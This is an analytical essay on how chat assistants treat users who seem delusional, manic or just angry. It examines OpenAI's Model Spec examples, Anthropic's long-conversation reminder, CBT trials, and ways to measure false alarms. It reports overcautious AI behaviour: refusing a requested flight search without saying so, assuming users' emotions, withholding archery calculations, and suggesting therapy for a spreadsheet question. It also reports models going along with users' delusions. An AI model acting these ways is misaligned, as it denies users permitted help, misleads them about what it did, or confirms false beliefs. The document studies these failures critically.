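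Trials suggest that cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with schizophrenia modestly at best. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues, 2014) pooled 33 trials and found that the therapy reduced symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by 0.25 standard deviations more than the comparison treatments did. In trials where assessors didn't know who had received the therapy, the difference was only 0.08. *Cognitive behavioural therapy in clozapine-resistant schizophrenia* (Morrison, Pyle and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 487 people whom the drug clozapine hadn't helped enough, and found no clear benefit after 21 months.

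A newer version of the therapy has done better. In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme) with befriending*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) assigned 130 people with long-lasting persecutory delusions either to this therapy or to the same amount of friendly conversation about neutral subjects. The assessors didn't know who was in which group. After six months, the therapy group's conviction in their delusions had fallen about 11 points more than the other group's on a 100-point scale.

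The comparison with friendly conversation suggests that kindness and attention alone don't account for the benefit. But the programme also dealt with sleep, worry and self-confidence, and helped patients go out and test their fears, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from discussing evidence. The patients had agreed to months of sessions with trained therapists, and none of these trials shows that an assistant could talk a stranger out of a delusion in one night. The better reason for an assistant to copy the therapists' manner is that it is respectful.

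An assistant also has to give its opinion sooner than a therapist, who can wait until next week, when she knows the patient better. Ruth may never open this conversation again, so if she asks whether presenters can read her thoughts, the assistant should say that they can't and explain why. It can still ask what made her think so.

### Three tests, and how Owen fares

Owen argues with the assistant about PSA tests, sometimes calmly and sometimes in capitals. An assistant could easily start treating his anger as a symptom, and three questions would expose this.

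One test is whether the assistant would discount the same words from a calm user. Suppose Owen writes calmly on Tuesday that a large European trial found that PSA testing prevents deaths, and writes the same thing in capitals on Thursday. His argument is equally good on both days, so it should have the same effect on the assistant's answer. Different treatment is sometimes fair. The assistant can reasonably trust Ruth's mental arithmetic less after three sleepless nights than after a good night's sleep. But it needs evidence that a user's state affects the kind of judgment in question, and capital letters aren't evidence about Owen's ability to read a trial.

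It also matters whether the assistant still answers the argument. Owen is right about the trial. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) reported in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* that, after 23 years, inviting men for testing had prevented about one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited. An assistant that engages with him would concede this, then explain that testing also finds many cancers that would never have caused harm, and that treating them can leave men incontinent or impotent. If it says only that it understands his frustration, it is managing him, a habit chatbot users have complained about. It can mention his anger as long as it also deals with the trial.

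The last question is whether any reply from Owen would count against the suspicion that he is ill. Suppose the assistant suspects mania and takes his anger as agitation. If it would also take calmness as an effort to hide his symptoms, and denial as lack of insight, nothing he says can clear him. This reasoning breaks the rules of probability, because if an angry reply makes mania more likely, a calm one must make it less likely. Say there is a 2 per cent chance that Owen is manic, and that 60 per cent of manic users and 30 per cent of other users would reply angrily to being contradicted. An angry reply then raises the chance of mania to about 4 per cent, and a calm one lowers it to about 1 per cent.

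Even after an angry reply, there is a 96 per cent chance that Owen isn't manic. If he asks why the assistant hasn't changed its answer, it should talk about the men whom testing harms and not mention his use of capital letters.

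## What do published rules tell assistants to do, and how have they worked?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes rules for users with beliefs like Ruth's. It is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives sample replies, good and bad. The version of 27 October 2025 has a section headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania", in which one sample user thinks that television newscasters can read their thoughts.

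The section used to cover only self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended it to delusions and mania in that October's update, about three weeks after it changed GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to detect distress more accurately.

### What the rule forbids

Under the rule, the assistant should acknowledge a user's feelings but must not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause distress. It should also try to recognise "potential signs of delusions or mania" and respond safely and with empathy.

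The ban on affirming ungrounded beliefs depends on the belief, not on the person's health. An assistant can refuse to agree that television presenters read Ruth's thoughts without first deciding that she is psychotic, and it should refuse in the same way if she is well. This is a good way to write the rule, because an assistant knows far more about how television works than about a stranger's state of mind.

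The rule is less helpful for Ruth's belief about her neighbour, because "ungrounded" could mean that the evidence is against a belief or only that the assistant hasn't seen any evidence for it. On the second reading, most of what people say about their own lives is ungrounded unless they supply evidence. The first reading is more sensible and fits OpenAI's examples. It also lets the assistant change its mind. If Ruth sends a photograph of a scratched lock, her belief has some grounds, and the rule doesn't stop the assistant from taking it more seriously.

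OpenAI gives each of its rules one of five levels of authority. A user-level rule is a default that the user can explicitly switch off, but nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. The rule on delusions is a root rule, so Ruth can't get ChatGPT to confirm her belief about presenters by telling it to agree with everything she writes.

### Newscasters who read thoughts

OpenAI's simplest example is a one-sentence message saying that the newscasters on the TV can read the user's thoughts. The message doesn't mention sleep, mood or fear, so the belief is the only sign of illness, but OpenAI's heading still calls it a delusion. That is a fair guess for a claim this strange, though some people who type it will be joking or trying out a line of dialogue.

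In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant remarks that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences. It then asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking about. This is the right question because it directs attention to the misses. Suppose someone has 300 thoughts during a nightly bulletin, and one in 100 happens to match something the presenter says. They would have three matches and 297 misses each night, or about 20 matches a week, which would be very persuasive if they never counted the misses.

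So the assistant argues with the belief, but gently, and treats the user as someone who can weigh evidence. It resembles the therapist who would have Ruth think about giraffes and count the mentions.

But the assistant never gives its own opinion. It even begins by granting that the user seems to have "noticed a strong link" between their thoughts and the news. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant agrees that the newscasters seem to pick up on the user's thoughts. The two openings differ, since you can notice a link that is only chance, but a frightened person could easily miss the difference. This may do no harm as an opening. If the user then asks "so do you believe me?", the assistant needs a plainer answer, and OpenAI gives no example of one.

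### The same belief with distress

In another example, the user adds that this is starting to stress them out and asks for help working out why the newscasters may be targeting them. OpenAI repeats the reply about coincidences and marks it as having "minor issues" because it doesn't respond to the distress.

In the preferred reply, the assistant says it is sorry the user feels stressed and that it can't tell them why the newscasters would be singling them out. It adds that such experiences can be a symptom people notice under stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust, and gives a crisis number in case they feel unsafe.

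The assistant no longer gives an argument. The user asked a question with a false premise, and the assistant didn't challenge it. "I can't tell you why" is also what you would say if there were a reason and you didn't know it. Instead of offering evidence to weigh, as it did before, the assistant now offers a cause for the belief, which is close to what Strawson meant by managing someone.

Distress alone is a poor reason for that change. In laboratory studies, acute stress impairs reasoning only slightly, which might justify shortening the argument but not leaving it out. OpenAI could instead argue that a scared person may want comfort first, and that a mistake would do more harm here because this user has asked the assistant to help build up the belief.

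Still, the assistant could have done both by adding one sentence saying that a television can't pick up what a viewer is thinking. That would have answered the question and might also have been the most comforting thing in the message. OpenAI's marking is compatible with this, since it treats the reply about coincidences as incomplete here, not harmful.

### The flight to Iceland

The third user hasn't slept for two nights and feels incredible and closer to universal truths. They want to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots", and tell the assistant to search for tomorrow's cheapest direct flight to Iceland.

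OpenAI calls these prominent signs of mania. They are better evidence than the remark about newscasters in one respect. The user has described their own sleep and mood, so the assistant can see cause for concern without rejecting anyone's view of universal truths, which is consistent with Christensen's Independence principle.

In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's energy, mentions their lack of sleep, and says they might be making a big decision impulsively. It recommends resting and talking with a professional or someone close to them, and it doesn't search for the flight.

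It also doesn't tell the user that it isn't searching. That fits badly with OpenAI's rule against quietly applying a higher-ranking instruction that materially changes a reply, if doing so would mislead the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer has restricted the assistant to metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant is supposed to mention that it can't answer in miles. The traveller should be told at least as much, perhaps with "I'd rather not look up flights until you've slept".

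The assistant in this example discounts the user's judgment about what to do, though the two don't disagree about any facts. Research on mania gives some support for this. But looking up a fare doesn't commit the user to buying a ticket, and anyone can find one on an airline's website in a minute, so refusing to search may protect the user very little. It might also teach them not to mention their lack of sleep next time. However, waiting a night is a small inconvenience that can protect against an expensive mistake, and an assistant that does each step on request removes that delay.

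Instead of refusing or simply obeying, the assistant could have given the fares and said it was worried, or searched only for fully refundable tickets. OpenAI doesn't discuss either option. In the reply OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant finds the flights and also encourages the user ("Incredible that you have so much energy!"), so a model can't learn from the example whether the search or the encouragement was the mistake.

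In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar complaint about a later version of the document. He writes that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases.

In one difficult hypothetical case, Owen writes at five in the morning that he has been up for two nights and needs the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow because his sister is dying in Reykjavik. He is sleepless and in a hurry, but not elated. An assistant that had learned to connect missed sleep with sudden travel might tell him to rest and talk to a loved one.

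| What the user writes | Signs that prompt the reply | Does the assistant argue with the belief? | Does it discount the user's judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newscasters can read my thoughts | The belief alone | Gently, by raising coincidence and asking about misses | No, it asks the user to weigh evidence |
| The same, and it is stressing me out | The belief, the distress and a request for reasons | No, it describes the experience as a possible symptom | Largely, since it offers help but no reasons |
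| Find me a flight to Iceland tomorrow | No sleep, elation, grand ideas and urgency | No | Yes, it leaves the search undone |

Each example ends after the assistant's reply, so the user never gets to object. OpenAI's example shows how to answer someone who says that newscasters read their thoughts, but not how to respond if that person then says they did count the misses and there weren't any.

### How sure the assistant has to be

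OpenAI gives something like a threshold for suicide risk. The assistant should switch to a supportive, safety-oriented reply when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's safety or life, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. In the sample conversation, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope.

There is no equivalent for delusions and mania. The assistant should look for "potential signs", but the text doesn't specify how likely illness has to be before the assistant acts on them. A low threshold is fine for a kind word, but not for the Iceland reply, in which the assistant withholds something the user asked for.

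Suppose that helping a manic person take an impulsive flight is nine times as bad as refusing a flight search to someone who is well. The assistant should then refuse only if the chance of mania is above 10 per cent. If it starts from OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the signs in the message would have to be about 160 times as common among those users as among everyone else to reach 10 per cent. Two sleepless nights alone wouldn't be enough, because new parents and night-shift workers have them too, but together with elation and a trip to connect the final dots they might well be.

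### Rules for ordinary disagreement

In the same document, OpenAI says that when a user simply disagrees, the assistant shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with them. It also shouldn't try to persuade people or steer them towards goals of its own.

These rules work quite well in Owen's case. When he cites the European trial of PSA testing, the assistant can concede the point, because the trial gives it a reason other than pleasing him. If he only repeats himself in capitals, it should keep its answer. Either way, it can set out the evidence and leave the decision to him.

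Conciliationists hold that a peer's disagreement is a reason to lose some confidence even when the peer gives no new argument, so they might worry about the word "solely". The wording is strictly compatible with their view, because becoming less sure when a reliable person disagrees is different from giving in to please that person. But a model may not learn the distinction, and the small models that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pressure often became worse at accepting good evidence.

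The ban on sycophancy is a user-level rule, so Owen could switch it off and have the assistant cheer on whatever he has decided, but Ruth can't do the same with her belief about presenters. The difference is reasonable because affirming a delusion can do much more harm than flattery. It also makes it important how the assistant classifies a disagreement. If it mistakes the story about the neighbour for a delusion, Ruth loses some control over the conversation, and OpenAI gives no procedure for noticing and correcting the error.

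A root rule on fairness better protects a user who is wrongly suspected. Under this rule, the assistant should ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that gets five out of five when the student is called Mike must get the same score when the student is called Maria. The rule is mainly about demographic details and protected traits, but the same reasoning applies to Owen's capital letters, which are irrelevant to his argument.

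In its rules on mental health conversations, OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid judgment, stigma and dismissiveness, and not to offer diagnoses. These rules, also user-level, restrict what the assistant may tell Ruth about herself. But an assistant could follow all of them and still silently decide that nothing she says about her flat is worth checking.

### Later versions

OpenAI has updated the document at least three times since. In December 2025 it added principles for teenagers, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The difference between false and unsupported matters for Ruth, because her claim about the presenters' powers is false, while her claim about the neighbour's visits is so far only unsupported.

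The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its guidance around five values. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviours and dropped most of its detailed advice on style.

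OpenAI's release notes on these three updates don't mention delusions or mania. That is weak evidence that the section stayed the same, since OpenAI could have reworded it during such a large reorganisation without announcing the change separately. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

In a new passage, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, for instance, and help them think it over. It shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

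In the sleepless traveller's case, this would favour voicing the worry and then finding the fares. A defender of the original reply could answer that mania stops people from thinking a choice over, so leaving it to the user tonight doesn't respect their considered wishes. That answer is good if the person is manic, but it doesn't apply to someone the assistant has misjudged, so the missing threshold matters more under the new passage than before.

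These rules set out how ChatGPT should behave, which is not always how it does behave. OpenAI warned in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as partly a target for future behaviour. GPT-5.4, released four months after the rule on delusions, still sometimes went along with deluded users in the DelusionEval benchmark. A model may fail to follow even a root rule, which outranks other instructions.

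### Claude and reasonable disagreement

Anthropic's *System Prompts* covers cases like Owen's. A system prompt is text that a developer gives a model at the start of every conversation. In the 16 April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of people who seem to be manic or psychotic without knowing it, and to share its concerns openly. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude "should not be considered detachment from reality".

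Under Anthropic's wording, Claude can't count a reasonable disagreement as a symptom. Many doctors share Owen's view of PSA testing, so it is plainly a reasonable disagreement, and Claude can't count it as a symptom however he types it. OpenAI's section on delusions has no such sentence and would benefit from one.

The sentence's effect depends on what "reasonable" means, though. An assistant that already suspects Ruth is ill may judge her fear of the neighbour unreasonable because of that suspicion, and then the sentence doesn't protect her. It works better if "reasonable" means a view that a well person could hold on the evidence the user has. Her claim that someone has been in her home would then qualify, since plenty of well people believe this about their own homes and many of them are right, but her claim about presenters would not.

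Anthropic updates these prompts periodically, so the sentence may not apply to later models.

### A reminder in long conversations

The same prompt describes the long_conversation_reminder, a text that Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions over a long conversation. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

Users complained that these reminders made Claude suspect them of mental illness. They described conversations that went well for hours until Claude began to question their state of mind.

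Anthropic had good reason to worry about long conversations, because the experiment with Lee, the invented user, showed that some models support a delusion more readily after one. A model that is gradually coming to agree with a user's delusion might need a prompt from outside.

But the length of a conversation is weak evidence about the user. People have long conversations with Claude because they are writing a novel or debugging a program, and a reminder triggered by length appears in those conversations too. The reminder is not evidence of illness, but a model could easily treat it as such because it is attached to the user's latest message. If Claude becomes more suspicious after the reminder and the user has done nothing new, the extra suspicion has no basis.

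### When ChatGPT told people to take a breath

OpenAI admitted to a related fault in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026). It said the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and that the new model would cut back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opens with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", though the user hadn't suggested they were broken. OpenAI calls the statement unnecessary and unhelpful.

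The new model's answer is only a partial improvement. It drops that opening but begins by saying that people who struggle with dating there don't usually have something wrong with them, which is the same reassurance applied to people in general. It later tells the user what they tend to want from a relationship, based on how they talk about relationships, although the user has asked only one short question in the example.

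The assumptions could be about a user's motives as well as feelings. When another user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant starts by saying what it can't do, in case the arrows are meant for a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight.

OpenAI's criticism of its older model is better evidence than a complaint from outside, because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any user can and published the replies for others to judge. Still, a company announcing a new product has some reason to exaggerate the faults of the old one. According to its release notes, OpenAI had already tried to fix the tone by adjusting GPT-5.2 Instant in January to sound more natural and in February to be more measured. It then adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant again two weeks after releasing it.

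OpenAI had trained its models to detect distress, and a few months later GPT-5.2 was detecting it in people who were fine. The timing is consistent with the earlier training having caused the problem, but OpenAI doesn't give this explanation, and GPT-5.2 differed from earlier models in many other ways.

The fault in this episode, a condescending manner, also differs from the one that would harm Owen. GPT-5.2 Instant misjudged how the user in San Francisco felt, but it still answered the question in full, with six reasons. The user had not disagreed with it, so the example doesn't show whether the model also gave less weight to the arguments of people it thought were upset.

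### What complaints can establish

A person who writes "it treated me as ill, and I'm not" may be right, but someone in the middle of a manic episode would write the same thing. You can't tell from the complaint alone which of them wrote it, and knowing how many people complained doesn't help much more.

The illustrative detector from earlier correctly flags 630 people in every million and wrongly flags 9,990. If the assistant told all of them that it was worried, and everyone it had flagged correctly complained but only one in ten of the others did, about 61 per cent of the complaints would come from people who had shown no signs of illness. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of people instead of 1 per cent, that share would fall below 2 per cent. You therefore can't use the complaints to work out the rate of false alarms, because you would need to know that rate to interpret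 them.

Transcripts are more useful than counts because readers can judge the response for themselves. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and Claude suggests that they see a therapist, any reader can see the mistake, whatever the person's medical history. A few such transcripts are enough to show that the problem exists and what triggers it, but not how common it is.

Complaints also don't cover the most serious version of the problem, in which an assistant stops giving a person's arguments any weight without saying so, because people don't notice this the way they notice being told to breathe.

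### Measuring false alarms

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour fell by 65 to 80 per cent after its October 2025 update. The company worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, aiming to help the model recognise distress and respond to it with care. The improvement is large, but a model could achieve it and still become more suspicious of people who are merely annoyed. Checking for this requires testing the model on people who are well.

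The simplest test would use ordinary arguments about tax, football or PSA testing between an assistant and users with no sign of illness, and count how often the assistant brings up the user's mental state. It would need many conversations, because even a low rate matters across hundreds of millions of people. If the assistant never did this in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 conversations with no such cases, and ruling out 0.01 per cent about 30,000.

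A tester could look for silent discounts with pairs of conversations modeled on Mike and Maria. The tester would give the assistant the same correct objection twice, once from a calm user and once from a user who types in capitals or mentions a bad night, and compare how often it corrects itself. The objection's force shouldn't depend on the user's state, so a link to a published trial would work. If the assistant accepted the link from the calm user 80 times in 100 and from the other only 60 times, it would be discounting people for their manner, even if every reply was polite.
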